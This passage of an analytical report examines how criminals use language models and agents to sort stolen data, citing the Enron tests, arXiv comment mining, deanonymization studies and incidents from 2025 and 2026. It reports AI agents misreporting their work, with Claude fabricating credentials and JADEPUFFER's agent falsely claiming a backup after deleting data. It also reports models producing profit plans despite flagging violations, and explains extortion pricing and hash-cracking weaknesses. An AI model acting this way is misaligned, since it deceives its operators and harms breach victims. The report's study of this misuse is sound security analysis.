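Carlini and colleagues calculated the 40-cent threshold by assuming that a person could weed out false alarms at no cost. If checking a flagged password instead takes one minute and costs 50 cents, checking the standard tool's 300 genuine passwords and about 130 false alarms costs about $215. Checking the model's 600 genuine passwords and about 30 false alarms costs about $315. With the cost of reading the emails added, each genuine password costs about 70 cents by either method. This eliminates the standard tool's large price advantage, but it is also well above the few cents per password that the model seemed to cost.

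The researchers also warn that people shared passwords by email far more often in 2002 than they do now, so the counts are a poor guide to a modern mailbox. They ask readers to focus instead on the difference between the methods. A modern thief would find fewer passwords in the mail but would often have text messages and photos too, so the test with the phone pictures is useful even though it had only one subject.

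The models may have seen the Enron emails, or articles about them, in training, because the emails have been on the internet for more than two decades. The test on the author's phone pictures helps with this doubt. Nobody had published the pictures, so the model must have worked out what they showed from the pictures themselves.

The experiment's largest gap is that it didn't measure what an attacker would earn. None of the tests involved victims or payments, so they didn't show what a trader would pay to keep an affair quiet, or whether he would call the police. Carlini and colleagues concluded that each of their attacks was probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected this to change, because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold in three years.

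Six months later, their lead author wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) that almost everyone has something on their computer that a blackmailer could use, and that recent malware had begun to search for it. Criminals have used models to read stolen files, but the claim that almost everyone has such material is harder to support. The Enron test identified one affair in 150 mailboxes, although it covered only relationships, not faked qualifications or unpaid taxes.

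### Later measurements

*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues, October 2025) describes a similar search of a newer collection, the source files of 100,000 scientific papers on the preprint site arXiv. These files often contain comments that authors wrote to themselves or each other, which do not appear in the finished paper. To avoid paying a model to read billions of tokens of formatting, the researchers first removed boilerplate and repeated lines, which cut the text by 89 per cent, to under 275 million tokens.

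To choose a model, Dubniczky and colleagues hid 300 invented snippets, 200 of them sensitive, among real comments and tested 25 models on them. GPT-5 labelled 82.7 per cent exactly right. They chose Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model, because it got 80 per cent right at about an eighteenth of the price. The full run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The model flagged nearly 10,000 papers, mostly for personal details, quarrels between co-authors and confidential peer reviews. It also found 47 passwords, which the researchers checked by eye but did not try.

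Finding each of these passwords cost about $1, several times as much as in the Enron emails, because they were much rarer. Simple pattern matching again worked well for secrets with a fixed form. It found nearly 650 links to private files and folders on services such as Google Drive, and about two thirds of them opened without a further login.

The study also shows that a model's precision on one collection does not carry over to another. GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the Enron test, found all 50 planted passwords and similar credentials in a different collection but raised 13 false alarms, a precision of 79 per cent. Another of the study's models, Qwen, is open-weight. Carlini and colleagues suggested that AI companies could watch for customers who mine stolen data, but this would not catch a thief who runs Qwen privately.

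Connecting scattered facts about a person is more like the affair test than a search for passwords. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise each user's posts, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

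The agent was slow and costly to run on large numbers of people, so Lermen and colleagues also built a cheaper method. A model first extracts details such as occupation, interests and writing style from each profile. A numerical comparison then picks out the most likely matches among many thousands of candidates. Only these go to a stronger model, which compares them closely and either names one or gives no answer. With the threshold for answering set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the method matched 45.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older technique. Without the close comparison, it matched 4.4 per cent.

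People who link to LinkedIn from their profile are not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tried the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine, though the researchers could not fully confirm the matches. A thief could use the method to put names back on records for a few dollars each, which would make records without names more useful.

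### The same work at 2026 prices

The prices of the cheapest models have fallen less than one might expect. GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents per million input tokens in October 2025, according to Dubniczky and colleagues. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80 per cent, to 20 cents (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), while customers were seriously considering cheaper Chinese open-weight models. By September OpenAI was charging 10 cents for the next version, GPT-6 Luna. Prices can also rise. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised its rates in August 2026 before launching a new model at 15 cents off-peak, according to DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*.

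At GPT-4o mini's price, $60 to $100 buys 400 to 670 million input tokens. The same number would cost $40 to $67 with GPT-6 Luna, only a third less. OpenAI takes off another 40 per cent if the customer can wait up to eight hours.

The cost of analyzing sound and pictures has fallen faster. At the rates Google Cloud listed in late November 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 680 recordings would cost a little over $2 instead of up to $15. The million web images would cost roughly $100 to $300 instead of $10,000, depending on how many tokens each picture uses and assuming a very short answer for each. Having a person check the 210 flagged images at 50 cents each would add $105, which was a trivial part of the bill in 2025 but could now be half of it. Transcribing the Kennedy pages would cost about $70 to $90 if each yields 500 tokens of text, whereas paying a person to do it at a minute per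 page would cost more than $40,000. These estimates assume that the cheap model is as accurate as the models in the original tests.

The cost of finding the affair depends almost entirely on which model can do it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, as its successor did, a $3,000 run covered about a billion tokens. At OpenAI's September prices, reading a billion tokens would cost $10,000 or more with GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, $2,000 to $4,000 with the mid-range GPT-6 Sol, and $100 to $200 with GPT-6 Luna, or about a dollar per mailbox. Luna is about two years newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can probably make the same inference, though neither of the later studies repeated the test. If it can, a single $200 blackmail payment would pay for reading all 150 mailboxes.

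## AI-run break-ins of 2025 and 2026 that sorted their own stolen data

The Enron tests had no victims, so they could not show how a criminal would use the findings. In August 2025, three months after Carlini and colleagues published them, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for theft and extortion. In about a month, the campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

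The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt anything. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but says elsewhere that some exceeded $500,000.

### From stolen accounts to a ransom demand

The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions but left many decisions to it, including which data to copy. Claude took Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and technical documents covered by American arms export rules. The victims included a defence contractor and a financial institution. Claude then extracted thousands of individual records and organised them for sale.

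It also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from a victim. Anthropic published a simulated plan, which its staff wrote to resemble the real ones, targeting an organisation that depends on donors. The plan starts with what the thief holds: the budget, cash reserves, salaries, and a list of donors with their past gifts. The thief could demand money from the organisation, sell the donor list, blackmail the largest donors one at a time, or start with the organisation and turn to the other options if it refuses. The plan gives a price or a chance of success for the options and recommends approaching the organisation first.

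Claude read each victim's stolen financial files to set the ransom demand. The ransom notes included exact financial figures, employee numbers and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. They set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew after that. In a simulated note to a defence contractor, the thief presents the demand as a fraction of what the company would lose in cancelled contracts, fines and lawsuits.

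Carlini and colleagues had argued that criminals could not afford to give this much attention to each of many victims. At these prices, the cost of reading hardly matters. If only one of the 17 organisations had paid the lowest demand, $75,000, the average takings would have been about $4,400 per victim. That would pay for reading 220 mailboxes at every organisation, at the Enron affair test's cost of $20 per mailbox.

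A thief can learn from a victim's accounts how much money it has, but can't reliably infer from them how much it would pay to keep a file secret. A charity with $2 million in the bank may still refuse a demand for $100,000 if it expects the thief to sell the donor list anyway. Anthropic did not disclose whether anyone paid, so outsiders can't tell whether the tailored demands earned more than a standard threat would have. It also did not report whether the operator approached individual donors or patients.

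### Stolen data graded by intelligence value

A spy can benefit from stolen data without the victim's cooperation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the group used Claude.

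The operators had Claude search one technology company's internal databases, pick out proprietary information and grade it by intelligence value. In an example Anthropic gives, Claude spent two to six hours working out how a database was organised, extracting account details, sorting the results by sensitivity and usefulness, and writing a summary. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

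The Americans who captured Iraq's files collected first and sorted later, which left them with a backlog. If a model sorts the material during the theft, the thief can avoid a backlog by leaving most of it behind. But the thief then depends more on the model's judgement, because he can't reread the files he didn't take.

Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move to each riskier stage and decided what data to keep. The percentage therefore measures how much labour the group saved, and gives little information about who made the important decisions. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that it was analysing stolen information, since a model mostly giving people advice would have written more.

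### Invented and overstated findings

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic published no error rate, so Claude's accuracy cannot be compared with the 95 per cent precision of the Enron password search.

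Some of these errors are easy to catch. A program can check in a second whether a stolen password works. But someone has to know the field or search the literature to discover that a supposed trade secret appeared in a conference paper three years ago. It is worse for a spy if the model grades a valuable file as worthless, because nobody is likely to reopen it.

Five to 20 minutes is also little time to check hours of sorting. If a summary lists 60 findings, a reviewer with 20 minutes has 20 seconds for each. Either some errors got through or someone checked the material later. Anthropic found evidence that the operators handed their access to other teams after the first round of collection, and those teams may have done some of the checking.

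The same errors create a different risk for an extortionist, because the victim has the original files. If a ransom note gives the wrong cash balance, the victim's finance director has reason to think the thief is bluffing about the rest.

### Doubts about the espionage report

Several security specialists did not believe Anthropic's account. The researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder (heise online, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

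The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that AI companies were using the incident to get rules that favour them. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

Most of this criticism was about whether a model could break into networks with so little help. The sceptics quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* accepted that AI speeds up log analysis and reverse engineering, which are largely reading. They also thought that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, but the 2026 cases have made that view out of date.

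The complaint about missing evidence still applies. Anthropic detected the activity only through its own monitoring, as Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) points out, so outsiders must rely on its account of how Claude graded the files. Anthropic also sells the model and used the same report to urge security teams to adopt AI. Its admission that Claude made things up is easier to believe because it doesn't make the product look good.

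### Nine Mexican agencies and 195 million records

Investigators recovered a forensic record of a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. The Israeli company Gambit Security analysed the record and concluded that one person had carried out the campaign between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The intruder took 195 million citizen records, about 150 gigabytes of data in all, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican* (2026). Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the records included tax and voter information. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

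The intruder used Claude for much of the break-in and an OpenAI model for much of the analysis. A 17,550-line program passed material from 305 servers to the OpenAI model, which wrote 2,597 reports. The intruder then gave these reports to Claude to guide the next steps.

Accounts differ on what the model was reading. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes the material as stolen documents. The security company SOCRadar lists running processes, settings and login details from the tax authority's servers, and says ChatGPT removed a bottleneck in exploring the network. If SOCRadar is right, the model mainly helped the intruder find more data, and the reports would reveal little about any citizen.

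The citizen records probably needed little interpretation. 150 gigabytes divided among 195 million records is under 800 bytes each, about the length of a short paragraph. Unless the intruder had compressed the data heavily, most records could hold little more than names, addresses, identity numbers and similar details, which ordinary database software can search. As with the OPM tables, AI analysis adds little to the value of such data.

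*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) contrasted the success of the break-in with the intruder's struggle to make money from it. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, thought the intruder may have aimed to create fraudulent identities, which would require customers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has discussed the break-in together with activity that continued into June 2026, so the intruder may have kept trying.

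### Price estimates without a buyer in Ethiopia

An intruder who broke into at least 14 companies in 2026 ran his AI agents on somebody else's server. The server's owner noticed, copied the intruder's working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, partly because he had asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name.

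For each successful break-in, Claude wrote the attacker a report that included a dollar estimate of what the stolen data might bring in, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a session in which Claude ranked several victims by projected value in a document titled "Goldmine". The attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to make money: extortion, selling the data or the access, sending fraudulent business emails, and stealing funds directly.

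OALABS found no sign in the logs that he made any money. He could have sold something through a channel the logs didn't cover, so this doesn't prove that he failed. But the estimates themselves were worth little to him, because a model can multiply a number of records by a price it has seen somewhere but can't make a buyer offer that price. Florêncio and Herley had found the same gap between face value and asking price in stolen bank credentials.

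The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, most of them when the man asked how to profit from the data. The models often recognised that an authorised tester would have no reason to sell it. He got his list anyway, so the objections cannot explain why he apparently earned nothing from it.

### JADEPUFFER's unusable ransom demand

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that an AI agent had apparently run from start to finish. Sysdig called the attacker JADEPUFFER. The agent repaired its own mistakes quickly, once going from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, but it handled the ransom much worse.

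Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reports that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server and deleted the originals. It displayed the decryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

The agent also left comments in its code that explained its choices. It ranked the company's databases by expected return and deleted those it called "high-ROI" (high return on investment). A comment claimed that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. If there was none, the agent correctly identified the most valuable data and then destroyed the only thing it could have offered to return or threatened to publish. The comment would also have misled any human operator who relied on it.

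The payment details were doubtful too. The Bitcoin address in the note is a common example in developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not rule out that the operator controlled it. The contact email address did not appear in any threat database, victim forum or abuse report that Sysdig checked.

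According to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thought an unskilled person was behind the agent. If so, the agent lacked instructions from anyone who knew how extortion works. In a few minutes, an experienced criminal could have supplied a wallet, a contact address and a place to keep the key, so later attacks may not fail in these ways.

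### Why a victim would pay

A reputation for keeping promises takes longer to acquire. Someone who pays to keep files private has to believe that the thief holds the files, will publish them if nobody pays, and will keep quiet after payment. Analyzing the files helps with the first belief, because a ransom note that quotes a confidential contract shows that the thief has it, but not that the thief will keep a promise. In the simulated notes in Anthropic's August report, the thief offers to delete the data and confirm the deletion, but a victim cannot check whether another copy exists.

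Established groups can point to how they treated earlier victims. Uren observes that DragonForce and FulcrumSec, which use language models to pressure victims, have a record of stealing data, negotiating and sometimes getting paid. The intruders in Mexico and Ethiopia had no comparable record, so a victim who got a message from an unknown address would have had little reason to expect that payment would end the matter.

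A thief also has to reach someone with the authority to pay and keep that person talking. In the August 2025 campaign, Claude created a separate contact address for each victim and prepared notes that appeared on the victims' machines. This gave the operator a way to communicate with each victim, though Anthropic did not report whether any replied. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large thefts followed by threats to publish, applied pressure in public by putting stolen material on a public website after taking more than a terabyte from a technology provider, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

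A hypothetical case shows how much the chance of payment matters. Suppose an extortionist demands $200,000 from each victim and one in 20 pays, for an average of $10,000 per victim. Cutting the cost of reading each victim's files from $2,000 to $20 adds $1,980 to the average profit per victim, while persuading one more victim in 20 to pay adds $10,000. If nobody pays, cheaper reading only reduces the extortionist's loss.

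Anthropic reached a similar view after studying the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that attackers were processing more stolen data than one person could handle manually, but that people still decided how to make money from it. It judged that AI reduces the cost and skill each campaign requires while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged". It expects attackers to respond by targeting more victims, including some who were previously not worth the effort. That would increase the total harm even if the average victim lost no more than before.

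### Stolen data that did harm without a ransom

Other operations in Anthropic's 2026 report did not depend on payment. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 organisations in a campaign against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software providers. The stolen material included party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions.

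With Claude's help, the activist built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. The activist published it on the dark web, where visitors could look up by name people connected with the targeted political movement. As in the Ashley Madison case, members of the public did the searching. Here, the AI let one person combine data from many separate thefts into a single directory without deciding in advance which records were worth reading.

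A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, much of it from Ukrainian and European targets. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The espionage group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one victim. It spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered the design, the list of hardware parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

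This was a theft of know-how, which Gilli and Gilli considered hard to exploit. The group understood much of the design within days, but it would still need parts and a factory to copy the drone. Understanding how the drone senses its surroundings may be enough for a military that wants to jam or evade it.

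## FulcrumSec: extortion built on AI analysis of stolen files

FulcrumSec is an extortion group that appeared in autumn 2025. It copies companies' data and demands money to keep it private, but doesn't encrypt anything. The intruders in Mexico and Ethiopia struggled to turn stolen data into money, whereas FulcrumSec negotiates with its victims and uses what it has learned from their files to justify its price.

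GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) gives the fullest description of the group's methods. GuidePoint, an American security company that works with extortion victims, found that the group gets in with access keys and passwords that companies have left exposed, often in log or configuration files. It then searches the copied files for more keys. It works almost entirely inside the cloud services where companies rent storage, and it prefers to copy whole databases. Because it doesn't encrypt its victims' files, the group has no encryption program to maintain and no decryption keys to manage. Good backups don't protect its victims, since restoring lost files doesn't remove the group's copy.

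GuidePoint counted 21 claimed victims by the end of June 2026, and Uren reported 25 in July. The *Fulcrumsec* page on ransomware.live, a site that tracks extortion groups, listed 30 by late November. All three figures rest on the group's own claims and are a poor guide to its income. GuidePoint notes that almost all extortion groups offer to keep victims off their public list, or remove them from it, in return for payment. The listed victims are therefore mostly those who did not pay.

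### One key that joined a lender's tables

GuidePoint's main example comes from a negotiation with an unnamed company. The stolen data included loan histories and credit scores, so the victim was probably a lender. FulcrumSec had copied two of the company's databases and sent the company a message explaining how it had linked the records in them. GuidePoint published a re-creation of the message, leaving out details such as the number of customers.

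A database keeps different kinds of information in separate tables, such as one for addresses and another for bank accounts. A key, a value that stays the same for a customer in every table, links the rows about that customer. In this case, nearly every table in both databases used the same key. FulcrumSec started from a table that listed names, birth dates, home addresses and an identifying number in readable form. One query on the key then added each customer's driving licence, bank account, phone number, employer, income, credit score, loan history and answers to security questions. For hundreds of thousands of customers, it also added staff notes "about the most difficult moments of their lives".

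The joined file is worth more to a fraudster than its parts because someone who applies for a loan in another person's name has to give the name, birth date, address, employer and income together, and may then face a security question. The company could not delete the key because its analysts needed it to work with the data. But it could have kept the most sensitive tables in a separate system with a different key, so that a thief who got into one system could not join everything.

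Ordinary database software joins the tables, just as it could have compared the OPM tables in 2015. Before that step, a language model helps work out which of many unfamiliar tables matter and how they connect. It also helps with the notes, because a database query can retrieve them but can't separate those about a bankruptcy from those about a bereavement. If there were 300,000 notes of 200 tokens each, a model could read them all for $6 at 10 cents per million tokens, OpenAI's lowest price in September 2026. A person spending 15 seconds on each note would need 1,250 hours. GuidePoint does not report whether FulcrumSec used a model to read the notes.

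### Why hashing a short number protects little

Some of the lender's tables stored the identifying number only as a hash, made with the standard hash function SHA-256. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, so a company can check whether two records contain the same number without storing the number itself. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the string.

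If there are few possible inputs, a thief can hash every one and see which results match the stolen hashes. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds. If it saves each number beside its hash, the thief can look up every stolen hash in that list, so recovering a million customers' numbers takes hardly more work than recovering one. FulcrumSec told the lender that it had recovered millions of numbers in minutes.

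The same function protects a long random secret well. A 12-character password of random letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, and the same computer would need about 10 million years to try them all.

Two changes make short numbers harder to recover. The first is a salt, a random value that the company stores with each record and mixes into the input before hashing. The same number then produces a different hash for each customer, so the thief has to start again for each one. The second is a deliberately slow hash function. At 100 guesses a second, finding one nine-digit number takes 58 days on average, so a million customers would take one computer about 160,000 years. FulcrumSec told the lender that it would not have tried to recover the numbers if the company had used a slow hash function, and pointed out that the company had protected its customers' passwords properly.

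Even these measures protect the customer list as a whole better than any one person on it. A thief targeting one wealthy customer could split the 58 days of computing across 100 rented computers and finish in about 14 hours.

Other tables had even weaker protection. The lender had shifted each character by a fixed amount, so that "1" became "9" and "2" became a colon. A one-line program undid this. Programmers have known about both weaknesses for decades, and a thief doesn't need AI to exploit either. But a model can help a less skilled thief by recognising the kind of protection from a few sample rows and writing the program to defeat it.

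### The evidence that the group used AI

GuidePoint inferred that FulcrumSec had used a model on the lender's data, but did not observe it. The analysis seemed too complex for the group's known abilities, and the negotiation was short. GuidePoint argued that without AI, the thieves would have needed inside knowledge of the databases or a long period of concentrated human work. It also thought the messages were clearer and more precise than those of groups who are not native English speakers.

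Each of these grounds is open to doubt. GuidePoint itself notes that the group sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers, which would explain the clear messages without AI. Even if the negotiation was short, the analysis could have started long before it. The *FulcrumSec* entry in Malpedia, a reference database on hacking groups and their software, records the group's claim that it spends months analysing stolen data before contacting a victim. If one key connected nearly every table, as the group wrote, an experienced database administrator might have found it in a day.

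Other thefts provide better evidence. Uren reports that after breaking into the technology company Avnet, the group claimed to have stolen an OpenAI access key from it and used the key to have ChatGPT summarise Avnet's own data. If that is true, Avnet, not the thieves, paid for the analysis. The security company Arete also reports in *Emerging cyber threat trends* that it has seen FulcrumSec and two other groups, INC Ransom and Settra, use AI to help analyse stolen data. FulcrumSec therefore likely uses models regularly, though nobody outside the group can measure how much work they saved it in the lender's case.

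### Setting the price from the files

Most extortionists set their demand by looking up the victim in a business directory such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo, according to GuidePoint. Details listed there, such as the company's size and funding, indicate how much it could afford. FulcrumSec instead justified its price to the lender by describing what it had taken. GuidePoint believes the analysis gave the group a firm position that it had little reason to abandon.

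The analysis matters because a victim's ability to pay differs from its reason to pay. For a company that thinks only of its own losses, paying is worth at most

(reduction in the chance of a leak) × (loss from a leak).

Suppose a company expects a leak to cost it $20 million. It is sure that the thieves will publish the files if it doesn't pay, and it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a leak even if it does. Paying therefore reduces the chance of a leak by 60 percentage points, which is worth up to $12 million. If a detailed account of the files convinces the company that a leak would cost $30 million, paying is worth up to $18 million.

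The effect is much smaller if the company distrusts the thieves. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a leak even after payment, the same account raises the value of paying only from $4 million to $6 million. Good analysis and a reputation for keeping promises therefore reinforce each other, and a newcomer lacks that reputation even if it has the best model.

The loss in this calculation includes only the damage that payment could prevent. GuidePoint lists two American rules that limit how much payment can prevent. A bank has to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious incident, and a publicly traded company has to disclose an incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. A company under such a duty cannot keep the theft itself secret by paying and can only hope to keep the contents private.

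The thieves' description of the stolen files also helps the victim. A company often needs weeks to establish what an intruder took, and it cannot warn the right customers until it knows. A precise description shortens that work and may show that the loss is smaller than the company feared.

FulcrumSec may still base its demands mostly on what a victim can afford. According to Malpedia, the group calculates them from the victim's finances. It could choose the figure that way and then use the stolen files to justify it.

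### Claimed lawyers and ready-made reports

DragonForce, the third most active ransomware group in the second quarter of 2026, instead pressures victims by claiming to employ lawyers. It makes the same claim in advertisements for affiliates, the criminals who use its ransomware in return for a share of what they collect. GuidePoint considers the claim almost certainly false and believes the group uses a language model in the lawyer's role. The claim suggests to victims that the group knows which authorities they have to notify and what a leak could cost them in court.

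GuidePoint's main reason is that it would be absurd for a criminal gang to have its own experts in international data law. That makes real lawyers unlikely, but a gang could have made the claim without AI. A model becomes useful when the victim asks a question, because it can produce a confident answer about the law of almost any country. With the stolen files, it can also make the threat more specific. A payroll might show that the company employs people in Germany, and an internal email might show that managers knew of the break-in a week before they told anyone.

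Models also make mistakes about the law, but a threat can work even if its legal claims are wrong. A small firm without a lawyer might not notice an invented rule, especially with a deadline two days away, though a large company's lawyers soon would. GuidePoint recommends that victims leave negotiations to trained professionals and get expert legal advice on their reporting duties.

FulcrumSec also writes for people outside the negotiation. After the Avnet theft, it sent a finished report to vx-underground, a site that collects malware and malware research. The report included a full list of the files, an explanation of their contents, images of some files and the reasoning behind the group's logo. According to Uren, vx-underground remarked that this left it with nothing to research or write.

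After the Sony theft, reporters had to search the emails themselves. A thief with a model can use a report like this to point them to the most damaging files and supply a summary. The summary is biased, because the thief gains if the breach looks as bad as possible. GuidePoint found that FulcrumSec repeatedly calls its latest breach the worst it has ever seen.

### The theft from Novo Nordisk

In June 2026 the group demanded $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Most of what is publicly known about the break-in comes from the thieves. They told DataBreaches.Net, in *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* (2026), that they got in during March with an access token found in the code of an obscure company web page. The token gave them access to some of the company's source code, which contained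 credentials that led to other systems. They estimated that they stayed for about two and a half months.

FulcrumSec sent DataBreaches a list of more than 700,000 files and some of its correspondence with Novo Nordisk. The correspondence included stolen credentials that the group had sent the company as proof, according to Arghire's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack*. Novo Nordisk disclosed the incident on 11 June and, by the group's account, stopped replying. Five days later FulcrumSec published 264 gigabytes of data.

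The group's account contains at least one apparent discrepancy. It said on its website that Novo Nordisk had negotiated for "several weeks" before 11 June, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. But the correspondence it gave DataBreaches began on 1 June, only ten days earlier, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. There may have been earlier messages that the group did not share.

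Novo Nordisk has confirmed much less than the group has claimed. The table compares the two accounts.

| Subject | FulcrumSec's claims | Novo Nordisk's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | 1.3 terabytes in 700,717 files | "certain non-public data", with no amount |
| Systems entered | Cloud services including GitHub, Amazon, Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face and Okta | A limited number of internal systems |
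| Trial patients | About 11,500 coded records | Coded records from some trials |
| Doctors and trial staff | Details of 46,843 Danish physicians, 2,852 trial staff and 506,007 investigators at the research company IQVIA | Health professionals' names and contact details may have been exposed |
| Drugs | Recipes for Ozempic and other medicines, and five undisclosed drug programmes | No confirmation |
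| AI | 33 trained models and 75 datasets | No confirmation |

Reuters could not immediately verify the published data. Thomas Willkan, head of research at the security company Lab-1, told Reuters that FulcrumSec is "usually quite legit" about its abilities and its claims. That is some reason to believe the group about what it took, but its estimates of what the material is worth need separate evidence.

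A similar gap between claim and confirmation appeared three months later, when FulcrumSec claimed a theft from Manchester Airports Group in Britain. CircleID's *FulcrumSec Claims 86 GB Data Theft in Manchester Airports Breach* reports that the airport operator confirmed a breach but not the group's version of its scale or method. The size is also unclear. CircleID says the group claimed to have stolen 86 gigabytes, while Muncaster (2026), in *FulcrumSec Claims Responsibility for Manchester Airport Group Breach*, reported that it had leaked 550 gigabytes.

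### What reading the files would have cost

The Novo Nordisk files contained less to read than their 1.3 terabytes suggest, because AI models and datasets made up 1.06 terabytes, or about four fifths, and people don't read model weights. The number of files is a better measure of the reading involved. A person who spent a minute on each of the 700,717 files would need about 11,700 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work, which would cost about $350,000 at $30 an hour.

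An extortionist who hoped for $25 million could have justified that expense. If one victim in 20 paid such a demand, the group would average $1.25 million per victim, more than three times the cost of the readers. Time and secrecy were bigger obstacles. To finish within ten weeks, the group would have needed about 30 full-time readers, and any of them could have gone to the police. At 2,000 tokens per file, the cheapest OpenAI model would have read all the files for about $140. The cost estimates for the human readers and the model are both likely to be too high, because many of the files were probably program code that nobody needed to read in full.

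In this case, cheap analysis mainly removed the need for a staff to read the stolen files. The break-even rule shows that a $25 million demand is large enough to cover the cost of human readers, but it doesn't account for whether a small gang can recruit them.

### A valuation that the thieves could not check

According to Uren, FulcrumSec told DataBreaches that it had set a team of AI agents to analyse Novo Nordisk's private models. The group believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. Uren's summary does not explain how the agents or the group reached this figure.

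The group also admitted that it could not judge the models itself. "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads", it wrote on its website, adding that it would need time to consult enough experts. The three models it released as samples dealt with chemical structures, images of cells, and a combination of chemicals and peptides, the short chains of amino acids from which drugs like Ozempic are made. An AI agent can read such a model's documentation and describe its purpose. But someone has to test the model against laboratory results to find out whether it predicts well, and has to know what competitors already have to tell whether it saves years.

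The agents could turn files that the thieves did not understand into a confident description, but the thieves still could not tell whether the description was right. Novo Nordisk's scientists could tell, so if the description was exaggerated, the company would have known that it was negotiating with people who did not understand the files.

After the refusal, FulcrumSec said it was exploring private sales. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports that the group later published a second collection of about 1.05 terabytes, with 30 models, 70 datasets and roughly half a terabyte of microscope images of cells. The group claimed "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers, but said it had preferred to give the material away rather than let a laboratory in Suzhou skip a decade of research "for a few million dollars".

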